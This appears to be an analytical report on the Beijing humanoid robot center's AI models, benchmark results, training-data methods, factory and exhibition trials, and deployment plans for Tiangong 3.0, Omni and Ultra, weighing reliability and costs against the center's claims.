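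| Task for Tiangong 2.0 | XR-1 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and press a button | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Close and lock a cabinet door | 85% | 25% | 0% |
| Stack cups | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Put a biscuit box on a shelf | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Insert a toy block into a slot | 55% | 20% | 0% |
| Put tools in a toolbox | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Assemble a valve | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Sort screws into a storage box | 15% | 0% | 0% |
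| Average of all 20 tasks | 72.0% | 41.0% | 38.0% |

XR-1 is clearly the best of the three overall, but the size of its lead calls for some caution because Fan and colleagues work for or with the center and trained the rival models for these tasks themselves. The gap was much smaller on a single industrial arm, where XR-1 scored 75.3 per cent and π0.5 scored 67.5. XR-1 did worst with small parts that need precise placement. It might miss a tiny screw by a few millimetres or drop it on the way, which is discouraging for its use in assembly.

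Other experiments help explain why XR-1 works. On six tasks with a two-armed robot, the model succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time without the first two stages and 81.6 per cent with them. The experiments also gave direct evidence that handling skills can transfer between types of robot. Training on the same two tasks across three types, including Tiangong 2.0, produced an average success rate of 62 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when each robot was trained on its own recordings.

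### Standing up while doing it

XR-1 supplies targets for the arms, but a two-legged robot also needs its motion-control policy to keep it upright as the weight in its hands changes. In the box-carrying study, Tiangong 2.0 Pro used one policy for its legs and a separate controller for its arms. The center's TG-VLA is meant to control the whole body.

Fan and colleagues tested much less of this problem. Their robots had simple two-fingered grippers, and the 20 tasks for Tiangong 2.0 were ones a robot can do while standing at a table. The 75 per cent success rate for the biscuit box therefore does not measure walking to the shelf, finding a box in an unfamiliar place or carrying anything heavy.

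### One model instead of several

Each handover between separate programs can introduce a mistake. The vision-language model may output an instruction that the VLA can't carry out, and the world model may predict a movement that the arm can't follow. Pelican-Unify is the center's attempt to avoid these handovers. Ju Xiaozhu, the center's head of large models, told Beijing Daily that Pelican-Unify converts text, images, video and actions into a shared representation before it reasons and plans.

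*Pelican-Unify 1.0*, a paper the center published in May 2026, explains the method. A vision-language model reads the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and its recent actions, then writes a short explanation of how the scene should change and what the robot should do. The model compresses this reasoning into a set of numbers, z. A second network uses z to generate the robot's movements together with a video of the next few moments.

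The second network learns by removing noise. During training, the program mixes each real sequence of movements x with random noise ε,

x_s = (1 − s)x + sε

where s runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the real movements to the noise. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and follows that direction backwards, step by step, to a usable set of movements. It generates the video in much the same way, except that the images the cameras have already recorded stay free of noise.

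Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors,

L = λ₁L_text + λ₂L_video + λ₃L_action

and all three adjust the shared parts of the model. If the robot reaches for the wrong place, for example, the correction can also change how the model reads the scene. In a chain of separately trained programs, each would have to learn from its own mistakes.

The model averaged 64.7 on eight vision-language tests, compared with 58.2 for the Qwen model it started from. In RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, it succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time, ahead of π0.5 at 79.8 per cent but behind MotuBrain at 95.9 per cent. It also ranked first on WorldArena, a test of predicted videos, with 66.03 out of 100.

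The evidence from real robots is thinner. On an industrial arm, the center trained the model separately to plug in a network cable and to fit a waterproof connector, then tested it on doing both in a row. A Tiangong robot tried tasks such as pouring into a cup and sweeping debris into a dustpan. For three other tasks, including wiping a cup, the training data contained 50 videos per task but no recorded robot movements. The text describes the results as strong but gives no success rate for either robot. Its evidence that the model copes with new tasks is people's ratings of generated videos, which are a poor substitute for a real robot's success rate.

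*RynnUnify* (2026), published in October, describes a similar model from Alibaba and reports an average success rate of 46.7 per cent across three tasks on real robots. Those tasks may have been harder than the center's, so the figure doesn't show which model is better. But it is a reason not to expect the 93.5 per cent from RoboTwin in a real warehouse.

### How the center makes its training data

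The XR-1 experiments also show why the center puts so much effort into recordings. With 1 per cent of the first-stage data, the model averaged 29.2 per cent on six tasks. It reached 38.3 per cent with a tenth of the data, 53.3 per cent with half and 65.0 per cent with all of it.

The center makes many of its recordings at its data-collection base, where the mock rooms described earlier cover more than 30 settings in six categories. Wu reports that each robot has its own operator for jobs such as assembling small chips, folding clothes and stocking shelves. Other staff work without a robot, wearing headbands with cameras while they fetch things or work in a kitchen. The equipment records what they see and how they move.

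An operator's recording includes the exact joint movements that the robot needs to reproduce, but it is slow to make and ties up an expensive machine. A person wearing a headband can work naturally at normal speed, but someone still has to translate their movements into robot ones. In a small test with a tenth of the data, XR-1's average success rate was 38.3 per cent with Ego4D's videos of people added and 32.5 per cent without them. The difference was seven successes in 120 attempts, which could easily be chance.

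Staff then check, clean and label the recordings. Mu Chao, a product manager at the data base, told Wu that a recording must show the whole core task, with usable images and no collisions when the robot picks something up. These rules are sensible, but they may remove some useful examples, because a robot trained only on clean successes has had little chance to learn what to do after it knocks over a flask.

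*RoboMIND* was an earlier attempt to make such recordings consistent across robots. According to Fan and colleagues, it contains 69,274 recordings from five types of robot, including 15,702 from Tiangong 1.0. *RoboMIND* also uses the dataset to compare models that learn one task at a time, such as ACT and Diffusion Policy, with VLAs that learn many, such as OpenVLA and RDT-1B. It tests whether adding recordings from a simulated copy of the setting improves training.

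Pelican-VL offers a third way to collect data, in which the robot practises without an operator. The model chooses a task from the objects in view, a motion planner carries it out, and the system records the attempt. The same model interprets the scene during recording and later use, whereas an operator may rely on something that the robot's cameras can't see. Collecting data this way could be much cheaper, but the robot can record only tasks that its existing functions allow.

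### Why a mock kitchen may not prepare a robot for a factory

Mu told Wu that staff can rearrange the settings at any time so that robots don't get used to one layout. This helps, but a factory differs from a mock room in other ways too. The parts may be shiny or oily, the light may change during the day, and a conveyor may keep moving when the robot isn't ready.

Fan and colleagues tested how well XR-1 copes with changes in its surroundings, using a two-armed Franka robot. In the main test, XR-1 hung a cup on a holder 65 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent with a new background, and to 30 per cent with either different lighting or unfamiliar objects nearby. XR-1 still beat π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, under all these conditions, so its training did make it more robust. But a factory can't accept a robot whose success rate more than halves when the lighting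 changes.

The obvious remedy is to record more demonstrations in the factory. Fine-tuning XR-1 for a new type of robot and 20 tasks took 576 hours of graphics-card time, or three days on eight cards, which is manageable. Collecting thousands of demonstrations is harder because it means bringing operators and robots into a working plant. This may be worthwhile for a customer who makes the same product for a year, but probably not for one who changes products every week.

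### Is Guo right that autonomy will take longer?

The measured success rates support Guo's view that reliable autonomy is still some way off. XR-1 didn't exceed 90 per cent on any of the 20 tasks for Tiangong 2.0. In the ministry's sample job, a robot that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would fail 24 times an hour, ten times the permitted rate. Three attempts at the biscuit box would raise the robot's success rate from 75 to about 98 per cent if it noticed every failure and had the same chance each time. But a box that has fallen behind the rack may be out of reach for the second attempt.

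Twenty attempts are also far too few to prove a 99 per cent success rate, which by the rule of three would take about 300 successes in a row. The center may now have better systems than the version of XR-1 it tested in 2025, and a trial of about 300 attempts on Tiangong 3.0 would be more informative than another high score in a simulator.

None of this shows that the body will be ready before the software. To compare them, the center would need to measure how long its robots run between breakdowns as well as how often they complete a task. The software has also improved quickly. Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in April 2025, and XR-1, which came out about seven months later, had a much higher average on the same robot, at least in the center's own test.

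The answer also depends on how much autonomy a job requires. PIABOT's error-free factory trial suggests that a robot can already do one narrow job dependably in a fixed place, so a buyer with such a job may find the body is the harder part. Guo's forecast is much more convincing for a robot that must put any box on any shelf.

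## What work have the center's robots done so far?

The center's robots have moved boxes in an engine factory, inspected electrical cabinets, tested sports shoes by running in them and guided visitors round exhibitions. When the center or its partners name the robot, it is either Tianyi or one of the general-purpose Tiangongs. Nobody has publicly said that Ultra did any of these jobs, although it may have done the shoe tests.

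| Partner or event | Reported | Robot | Work | Control | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foton Cummins engine factory, Beijing | January and September 2026 | Tianyi 2.0 (wheels), Tiangong 2.0 (legs) | Moving boxes onto shelves | Autonomous, according to the center | Trial |
| State Grid company | March 2025 | Tiangong (legs) | Inspecting and switching electrical cabinets | Not stated | Probably a trial |
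| China Electric Power Research Institute | January 2026 | Not named | Power-grid inspection | Not stated | Probably a trial |
| Li-Ning sports laboratory | January 2026 | Not named | Testing sports shoes | Not stated | Joint testing |
| Bayer | January 2026 | None yet | Making, packing and moving medicines | – | Agreement |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | July 2026 | Not named | Guiding visitors | Autonomous, according to the center | Demonstration |
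| CeMAT Asia trade fair | November 2026 | Tianyi (wheels) | Assembly, picking screws, loading bins | Not stated | Demonstration |
| BAIC stands, Guangzhou motor show | November 2026 | Tiangong 3.0 (legs) | Greeting visitors, presenting cars | Not stated | In use at the show, payment not stated |

The accounts of these jobs describe what the robots attempted, but none includes a cycle time, the hours worked or a count of failures, so they don't show how well the robots did the work.

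### Boxes at an engine factory

Tiangong 2.0 and Tianyi were working at a Foton Cummins plant by January 2026, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). The plant is in Changping, in the north of Beijing, and Foton Cummins is a joint venture between the Chinese truck maker Foton and the American engine maker Cummins. The robots pick up boxes, carry them and put them down. X-Humanoid (2026) announced that month at CES, a technology show in Las Vegas, that they do this autonomously and adapt to different shelf heights and container types.

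The center and the factory describe the work differently. X-Humanoid said the robots were operating on an unmanned production line and had moved from controlled tests to live production. Eight months later, Baptista reported that the factory called the work an early-stage exploration. The factory's description deserves more weight because it is more recent and the factory isn't selling the robots. Both descriptions could be accurate if the robots handle real boxes on the real line for short periods. But if the line is unmanned, no worker is there to pick up a dropped box, so a failure count would be especially useful.

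Baptista names Tianyi 2.0 as the robot that lifts boxes of 8 to 12 kg onto shelves. The center's 2025 brochure (北京人形机器人创新中心) suggests one reason for choosing it over Tiangong 2.0, whose arms are each rated for 4 kg. Together they can hold 8 kg, which is enough for only the lightest boxes. The brochure gives no arm rating for Tianyi 2.0, but that robot weighs 88.5 kg and doesn't have to balance while it lifts.

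The center may also use its robots in its own workshop. Robots there carry boxes of parts to the engineers who assemble new machines, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). These may not be humanoids, since the brochure shows ordinary automated carts in the center's production system.

### Small parts at trade fairs

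At CES, Tiangong 2.0 also sorted parts using XR-1, the center's vision-language-action model. If its right arm missed a part, the left arm picked it up. This is a sensible way to keep one bad grasp from stopping the job, but X-Humanoid didn't publish how often either arm missed.

Tianyi did harder work in November at CeMAT Asia, a logistics trade fair. It assembled valve cores, picked screws, and loaded and unloaded bins, according to Gasgoo's *Knewbots and Beijing Humanoid Unveil Industrial Embodied AI Platform for Logistics* (2026). Knewbots, a subsidiary of the software company ThunderSoft, worked with the center on a system that coordinated Tianyi with other machines. A forklift moved heavy pallets and stored them on high shelves, while low mobile robots drove under racks and carried them to the workstations. Tianyi did the work that required hands, and a humanoid in a factory organised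 like this hardly needs to travel, let alone run.

In the center's 2025 tests of XR-1, Tiangong 2.0 succeeded in only 15 per cent of its attempts at each of the valve and screw tasks, which were among the model's worst. The center may have greatly improved the model since then, or the tasks at the fair may have been easier. A success rate from the fair would help to settle this, but Gasgoo doesn't report one. It also doesn't name a factory that uses the joint system, although the two companies have been partners since January and have shown their work at several events.

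### Electrical cabinets

The center's robots have been doing electrical work for longer. In March 2025, Xinmin Weekly (2025) described a Tiangong robot working in the distribution room of a company owned by State Grid. The robot held a detector up to several points on electrical cabinets to check for partial discharges, which are small sparks in damaged or ageing insulation. Finding them early can prevent a serious fault. The robot also opened and closed the switch in a bus-tie cabinet, which connects two sections of the electrical supply.

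Switching is the riskier of the two tasks. An inspector can repeat a measurement that the robot missed, but operating the wrong switch can cut off customers or cause a dangerous electrical arc. A useful trial would therefore count switching errors separately from missed measurements. The magazine gives neither figure, and doesn't make clear whether the robot worked autonomously or a person steered it.

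Autonomy matters less here than in a factory because a worker who steers the robot from another room is already out of danger. In its brochure, the center offers this kind of control for Tianyi 2.0, through a virtual-reality headset or a cockpit, and claims that one operator can take over several robots. If each robot needed five minutes of help an hour, one person could in theory look after 12, but the practical number would be lower because some robots would need help at the same time.

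The center later demonstrated electrical inspection in public. Ngo (2025) reported in *China’s Tiangong humanoid robot showcases running, stair-climbing and inspection skills* that the state broadcaster CCTV featured it in May 2025. At the World Robot Conference that August, some of the center's robots inspected power equipment while others sorted parts, according to an article on the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (2025).

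In January 2026, X-Humanoid said it had used humanoids for high-risk power-grid inspections with the China Electric Power Research Institute. The institute belongs to State Grid, so this may continue the work in the distribution room. The announcement doesn't give the robot's model, the site or the number of inspections, so "trial" is a safer description than "routine service".

The work also may not need legs. Distribution rooms usually have level floors, and according to the brochure, Tianyi 2.0 can open switchgear doors, press buttons and spot heat in infrared. The case for using Tiangong is stronger at the substation inspection points that wheeled robots can't reach.

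### Shoes that a robot can wear out

The center's work with Li-Ning, a Chinese sportswear company, is its robots' only known job that may consist of running. X-Humanoid said in January that it had partnered with the Li-Ning Sports Science Laboratory to use humanoids for long, high-intensity tests of athletic shoes. It didn't say which robot wore the shoes.

Tianyi has no feet, so the robot was presumably a Tiangong. Ultra is an obvious candidate because it had already finished a half-marathon, but the tests didn't necessarily require it. Tiangong robots could run at up to 12 km/h by March 2025, according to Xinmin Weekly, and the center's brochure describes steady treadmill running at 10 km/h, both ordinary jogging speeds for a person. X-Humanoid's announcement mentions Ultra only in connection with its races and running demonstrations.

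A robot could be useful for this because it can repeat nearly the same stride for hours. Shoe laboratories already have machines that press and bend soles many thousands of times, but a running robot also twists the shoe and scrapes it along the ground. But a robot doesn't run quite like a person. Its foot is stiffer, and Ultra takes unusually short, quick steps. Li-Ning would need to check that shoes wear out in the same places on robots as on people before relying on the results.

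The tests could be just as useful to the center. If the laboratory wanted to put 500 kilometres on a pair of shoes, a distance after which many runners replace theirs, the robot would have to run for 50 hours at 10 km/h. If it did so without a breakdown, the rule of three would put its mean time between failures above about 17 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. That is modest by factory standards, but much better evidence of durability than three sprints into a padded wall. X-Humanoid hasn't said how many hours its robot ran or what broke.

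### The agreement with Bayer

The agreement with Bayer, the German drug company, is at a much earlier stage. X-Humanoid said in January that the two would develop humanoid technology for making solid medicines, such as tablets, and for packaging, quality control, warehousing and logistics. It didn't name a robot, a factory or a starting date.

Moving boxes in the warehouse would be the easiest task to start with, since the center's robots already do something similar at Foton Cummins. Production is harder because drug makers have to show regulators that each process gives consistent results. Mistakes there are also more serious than an occasional dropped box, because a robot that puts the wrong tablets in a packet could harm a patient. The center would also have to repeat some of the tests for consistency whenever it retrained the robot's model, which would make frequent software updates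 expensive.

### Guides and presenters

Guiding visitors is probably the job closest to regular use. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, one of the center's robots led people around the exhibition area, described the center's achievements and answered questions. Gasgoo reports that it did this without remote control or a prepared script, but doesn't name the model or say how often staff had to step in.

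The center launched a humanoid robot tour guide in December 2025. When the guide reaches a main exhibition area, its software controls the lights and switches the videos on the screens, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Releases China's First Fully Autonomous and Unmanned Humanoid Robot Tour Guide* (2025). X-Humanoid said in January that Tiangong 2.0 was guiding visitors "at scale" in exhibition halls without staff, but it didn't give the number of halls or robots. The center also sells Tianyi 2.0 as a guide. According to its brochure, the robot replies within 1.5 seconds and visitors can interrupt it.

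In late November, Tiangong 3.0 robots joined the staff on the stands of BAIC, a Beijing carmaker, at the Guangzhou motor show. The robots greeted visitors, posed for photographs, danced and competed at push-ups, according to Gasgoo's *BAIC Group Unveils TienKung 3.0 at Auto Guangzhou 2026* (2026). They also explained the cars, including one with a temporary battery-rental price of 78,800 yuan. A language model answering freely could easily get a price wrong, so BAIC may well have given the robots fixed text for such details. Gasgoo doesn't say whether the robots worked from a script or whether BAIC paid for them.

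This is the clearest example so far of another company using Tiangong 3.0, the robot the center built for work. Meeting visitors at a motor show is a good early job for it because a clumsy answer does little harm and human staff can take over. A full-size robot on two legs attracts a crowd, but it could also fall on someone. Keeping people at a distance is harder at a motor show than in a factory, especially when the robot's job is to meet them.

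### Who buys the robots?

The center sells to companies exploring industrial uses and to universities and research institutes, according to Baptista. Research groups may buy a robot only to study it, so their purchases are weak evidence that the robots are ready for factories.

The wider market looks similar. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures on the more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Entertainment and performance accounted for 33.6 per cent, research and data production for 27 per cent, and service and guidance for about 19 per cent. Manufacturing accounted for only 12.8 per cent, or roughly 2,800 robots, and warehousing and logistics for 4.9 per cent, or about 1,100.

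Foton, one of the center's best-known users, is a brand of BAIC, another of those users. BAIC belongs to the city of Beijing, which is reportedly among the center's backers. These ties make it easier for the center to try its robots in a real factory and at a motor show. They also mean the companies may have reasons to host the robots besides the value of the work, so a repeat order from a customer without such ties would be more convincing evidence of the robots' value.

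The center has published no figures for sales or commercial deployments of its robots, according to Baptista. The pilot production line had made 1,000 robots by 29 January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government, but some may have stayed at the center to collect training data. Others may belong to outside companies, which can use the center's production lines to build and test prototypes.

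## Which robots does the center plan to deploy, where and when?

The center plans to put Tiangong 3.0 to work in factories, warehouses and dangerous places, and to sell the smaller Omni to developers, teachers and exhibition halls, among others. It promised to deliver Tiangong 3.0 in volume in the second half of 2026, but by early December it had not publicly confirmed that deliveries had begun. Ultra has no delivery date.

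### Industry first, homes last

The center is aiming at "3D" work, according to Yang and Kong. Industrial sites come first, commercial services second and homes last. Its trials and plans so far cover commercial services, industry, energy, inspection and logistics.

The order is sensible because a factory can leave its shelves in one place, keep visitors out and train its staff to work around a robot. A shop can do less of this, and a family can do hardly any of it. The center has good reason to wait before putting robots in homes, since Figure's humanoids finished only 56 per cent of their trials in homes they had not seen before.

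Even a slow robot is useful for dangerous work because it keeps a person out of danger. But if the robot falls over in a tunnel full of gas, somebody may have to go in and fetch it. The center's first market is therefore one where robots can be slow but must be reliable.

Xiong Youjun, who runs the center, told Sina Tech (新浪科技) that humanoids have only just started to enter factories and still give a lower return on investment than industrial robots or people (*直击WRC丨北京人形机器人正式发布天工Omni，熊友军此前表示Omni不会和其他厂商直接竞争*, 2026). This is easy to believe because he sells humanoids and has no reason to understate their returns. He also said the gap is closing fast, but gave no figures for the pace.

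Many of the first sites may be near the center. Li Quan, a deputy director of the Yizhuang development zone, told Wu that the zone is opening entirely to robots under a plan for 10,000 of them. The uses include factory work, health care, parks, shops, schools and power inspection. In one contest, 18 organisations took more than 30 products to a local park to tend plants, patrol and practise underwater rescue.

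A new robot is much easier to support at a nearby site because its engineers can get there quickly. But this also makes the robot look cheaper to run than it is, because a customer a thousand kilometres away would need its own technician and spare parts, or have to wait for both.

### What semi-automated work would look like

Guo didn't tell Beijing News how his semi-automated robots would operate, but engineers can divide the work between person and robot in several ways. An operator can steer the robot's arms through a headset while the robot keeps its own balance. With a little more automation, the operator clicks on a box in the camera image and the robot works out how to lift it. The robot can also do the whole job alone and call a person when it gets stuck.

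The last arrangement greatly lowers the success rate that the AI needs. Suppose the robot completes a share p of its tasks alone, and that the robot or its operator catches a share c of the failures in time to put them right. The share of tasks that end well is

p + (1 − p)c

If p is 90 per cent and c is 95 per cent, 99.5 per cent of tasks succeed. Without help, the AI would need a 99.5 per cent success rate to match that. The center's XR-1 model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the best of its 20 tasks with Tiangong 2.0, so semi-automated work is a much more realistic goal.

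This depends on noticing the failures, though. If c fell to 50 per cent, only 95 per cent of tasks would end well. A robot that carries on after putting a part in the wrong place is poorly suited to this kind of work, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

The operator also costs money. In the ministry's sample job of plugging in connectors, a robot that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would need help about 24 times an hour. If helping took a minute each time, one person could look after two robots. At the Guotai estimate's annual wage of 80,000 yuan, that adds 40,000 yuan a year to the cost of each robot. Better AI would reduce this cost by letting the same person look after more robots.

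An operator can do very little about a weak body. A stiff robot that starts to tip is halfway to the floor in roughly a second, and a person watching through a camera would need most of that time to notice and react. The operator also can't repair a broken leg remotely. Semi-automated service therefore reduces the demands on the big brain but not on the body or the small brain, which is a strong argument for Guo's plan to get those two right first.

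### Tiangong 3.0

Tiangong 3.0 is the center's main candidate for factories and hard physical work. When the robot was launched in February, the Beijing Municipal Government reported that it could cross obstacles, kneel, bend and turn round in simulated industrial settings, and keep working in confined spaces. Tasks such as reaching a valve near the floor require these movements far more than running.

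In June, the center announced the delivery plan for Tiangong 3.0 with D-Robotics (地瓜机器人), which developed the robot's S600 computer chip. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported on 5 June that volume deliveries would come within the year (*北京人形天工3.0将搭载旭日S600，计划于年内量产交付*, 2026). By 8 June, the announced date was the second half of 2026. None of the June reports gives the number of robots, which could be fifty or several thousand.

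Gasgoo's *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics* (2026) reports that the center used test data from Tiangong 3.0 to tell D-Robotics, its chip partner, how much computing power, electrical power and control precision the robot needed. It also reports more than a year of joint testing, but the two agreed their partnership only in November 2025, so testing may have started before they signed. Running hours and a fault count would be more informative than the number of months.

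A capable onboard chip improves reliability mainly by making the robot less dependent on a distant server. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 centimetres while it waits a fifth of a second for the server's response. A chip that draws less power also produces less heat inside the robot and leaves more of the battery for the motors.

Beijing Daily reports that the two companies compressed the original large model to less than 20 per cent of its size to fit the chip. The newspaper doesn't name the model. Compression would reduce the memory needed from 144 gigabytes to under 29 if it was the 72-billion-parameter version of Pelican-VL, or from 14 gigabytes to under 3 if it was the 7-billion-parameter version.

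One of the methods was distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. For each training example, the large network gives every possible output i a probability p_i, and the small one gives it q_i. In the usual form of the method, training reduces the mismatch

L = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i)

The small network learns more from this than from correct answers alone, because it also learns which wrong answers the large one scored as nearly right. The companies also simplified the model's architecture, which typically means using fewer or narrower layers.

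Compression usually reduces accuracy slightly, and small losses add up over a long job. If the success rate for each step fell from 99 to 98.5 per cent, a 50-step job would succeed 47 per cent of the time instead of 60. The center has not published success rates from before and after compression, so it is unclear whether the faster, more dependable computing outweighed the loss in accuracy.

TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *北京人形全尺寸通用人形机器人天工3.0将于2026年下半年量产交付* (2026) that the total cost of the robot should fall by more than 50 per cent. Two days later, Beijing Daily said only that the cost of key parts should fall markedly. Neither gave a starting cost, and halving the cost of a hand-built prototype would be far easier than halving the cost of a robot already in production.

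The center has not announced a price for Tiangong 3.0, and a lower cost also doesn't guarantee a lower price. If the price did fall in proportion to the cost, from the Chinese average of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, the robot would sell for 150,000 to 250,000 yuan. Only the bottom of that range is below the break-even price in the Guotai estimate, and even there the robot would have to match a worker's output.

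The savings could make the robots more or less reliable, depending on how the center achieves them. Replacing several circuit boards with one leaves fewer connectors to shake loose, while a cheaper gearbox might wear out sooner.

Customers can attach their own equipment to Tiangong 3.0 and program it with simplified tools. This should shorten set-up for factories that need unusual grippers or sensors, and Gasgoo expects it to lower deployment costs. It also complicates repairs. If a robot with another company's gripper keeps dropping parts, the customer first has to find out which company's product is at fault.

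### Omni

The center sells the 1.35-metre, 39 kg Omni in flagship, standard and basic versions, for uses ranging from software development and teaching to guiding and performing, according to Beijing Daily. Developers can access its joints, sensors, operating system and movement controls, so they don't have to build their own.

Xiong described Omni to Sina Tech as a lower-cost platform that suits mass production. He said it would not compete directly with the robot makers Noetix and Booster, because the center wants to supply a standard machine that other companies can build on. Sina Tech, Beijing Daily and Beijing News gave no price in their launch coverage, so it is hard to judge how cheap Omni is.

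Accounts of Omni's market also differ. Xiong said it was for industry, while Guo mentioned commercial services as well as light industry to Baptista. Beijing News adds rescue and housework, although homes come last in the center's strategy. The uses listed for the three versions are mostly research, teaching and display, and they are probably the best guide to who will buy Omni soon.

Guo's choice of commercial services suits Omni's size. If Omni's centre of mass is about 0.68 metres up, the same proportion of its height as assumed for Ultra, it would hit the floor with roughly 260 joules of energy in a fall, compared with about 660 for a 75 kg robot falling the same way. Omni could still hurt a child, but it is less worrying to have in a crowd.

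Omni's small size is more of a handicap in industry. The boxes that Tianyi lifts at the Foton Cummins factory typically weigh 10 kg, a quarter of Omni's weight. Omni would also often be unable to reach shelves built for adults. It could more plausibly sort small parts on a low bench, though a buyer might doubt that this job requires legs.

### Ultra

Guo imagines Ultra doing outdoor inspection and rescue work but gave no date, and the center has not announced a version of the robot for either job.

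Speed helps less in inspection than in rescue because the robot spends much of its time standing still. On a round of 20 inspection points, for example, it might travel 200 metres to each point and then spend two minutes taking measurements.

| Speed between points | Time for the round |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 84 minutes |
| 5 m/s | 53 minutes |
| 10 m/s | 47 minutes |

Running at 5 metres per second saves half an hour. Doubling that speed saves only about seven more minutes and quadruples the energy the robot must shed whenever it stops. An inspection robot could therefore save most of that time at less than half of Ultra's racing pace, which would also put less strain on its joints. Ultra would still need to cope with rain, mud and uneven ground, none of which it encountered on the track.

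### The pilot production line

Wu says the center's pilot production line in Yizhuang has separate areas for making joints, building small trial batches, demonstrating production, testing and storing parts. The joints come in several core models for different parts of the body, such as the hips, knees, ankles and elbows. Sharing joint models between body parts should make spares easier to stock and faults easier to trace.

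The center says the line can make 5,000 robots a year and that it completes at least eight a day in a single shift. At eight per shift, 5,000 robots would take 625 shifts, or two and a half every working day. The annual figure therefore looks like the line's maximum capacity rather than its actual output in June.

Huang Zhe (黄哲), the center's head of production, said that more robots will join the line next year and that robots will eventually make robots. Working on the line would be a useful trial for Tiangong 3.0 because the center would see every failure itself, but it would be weaker evidence of demand because the center would be its own customer.

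#### Checks before delivery

The center has not published a full list of the checks a robot must pass before it leaves. Wu saw two Tiangong robots walking back and forth in a yellow area of the test zone, which the engineers had instructed them not to leave. This was to prepare them for competition, but warehouse robots also have to keep to their lanes.

Beijing Youth Daily's *京津冀首个万台级具身智能机器人超级工厂规模投用* (2026) gives a better idea of what thorough checks involve. It describes a larger factory nearby, run by the manufacturer Lingyi (领益智造), which builds robots for other companies. Each robot there spends eight to ten hours in testing. An overhead rail carries it between stations that test functions, movement, communications and safety, and it simulates grasping and walking along the way. The factory records the tightness of every screw and the calibration of every joint under the robot's serial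 number.

Those records would help with two of the problems Guo's team had at the Games. If one robot runs differently from another, engineers can compare their joints. If a leg breaks, they can look for other robots with parts from the same batch.

Ten hours of testing can expose a loose cable or a badly fitted gearbox, but it is weak evidence of how long a robot will last. Testing many robots gives better evidence. If 1,000 new robots each ran for ten hours without a failure, the rule of three would imply a mean time between failures above 3,300 hours, though only for new machines.

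#### Whose thousand robots?

In June, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the center's pilot line and Booster's had each delivered more than 1,000 humanoids. It didn't say who designed the robots from the center's line or who received them, so the center's total may include other companies' robots and some that never left the center.

The center was not among Counterpoint's top five makers for the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Business Today's *优必选兜售“打工机器人”* (2026). Leju was fifth with 650 robots, so by Counterpoint's count the center shipped fewer than that. But a line making eight robots every working day would have produced about 950 in the same six months. Either the line often ran more slowly, or many of its robots stayed at the center, belonged to other companies or fell outside Counterpoint's definition.

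Definitions of "humanoid" vary. UBTech claims to have sold 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, but only 921 were full-size robots with powerful onboard computers. The other 15,202 were under 1.6 metres tall and included remote-controlled and pre-programmed machines. If the center publishes a sales figure, it will be worth checking how many of the robots are Omnis.

### Where the plans stood in early December

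| Robot | Plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong 3.0 | Volume deliveries in the second half of 2026 | No public confirmation that they have begun |
| Tiangong 3.0 | Cost down by more than 50 per cent | No price or cost published |
| Tiangong 3.0 | Work in car showrooms and at motor shows | Used on BAIC's stands in Guangzhou in November |
| Omni | Research, teaching, guiding and performance | Launched in August, no price or sales figure published |
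| Ultra | Outdoor inspection and rescue | No date |

Deliveries of Tiangong 3.0 had more likely than not yet to start, or were still small, by 3 December. That day, Yang and Kong wrote about Yizhuang's attempt to move humanoids from the workshop into use. They covered the center's strategy and Ultra's records but did not mention any deliveries of Tiangong 3.0, and large ones would have been an obvious thing to include. Some robots may have reached customers without publicity, since the center rarely discloses its sales, and it still had until the end of December to keep its main promise.

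The car plan has moved faster. At the World Robot Conference in August, a Tiangong 3.0 presented a car to visitors and found its own way through the crowd, Beijing News reports. The center said then that such robots would work in showrooms, at motor shows and on live streams, and hand over new cars to their owners. Three months later, Tiangong 3.0 robots were on BAIC's stands. The center's strategy puts industry before commerce, but the first outside company known to have used Tiangong 3.0 wanted it for dealing with the public.

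In factories, Tiangong 3.0 will have to compete with robots from UBTech, one of the center's large shareholders. On 29 November UBTech launched the Walker S3, an industrial humanoid that is 1.74 metres tall and weighs 59.3 kg. Its top walking speed is 2 metres per second, less than a fifth of Ultra's average in the 100-metre final. UBTech advertises up to eight hours of work at a time, batteries that staff can change without switching the robot off, and arms that come off quickly for repair.

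The company says these changes cut repair time by 76 per cent. For a robot that breaks down every 100 hours and used to take a day to fix, that would raise availability from 81 to about 95 per cent, even with breakdowns just as frequent. UBTech has also set a public target of 5,000 Walker S robots for 2026, which looks ambitious given that it sold 921 full-size robots in the first half. The center has given neither a repair time nor a shipment target for Tiangong 3.0.
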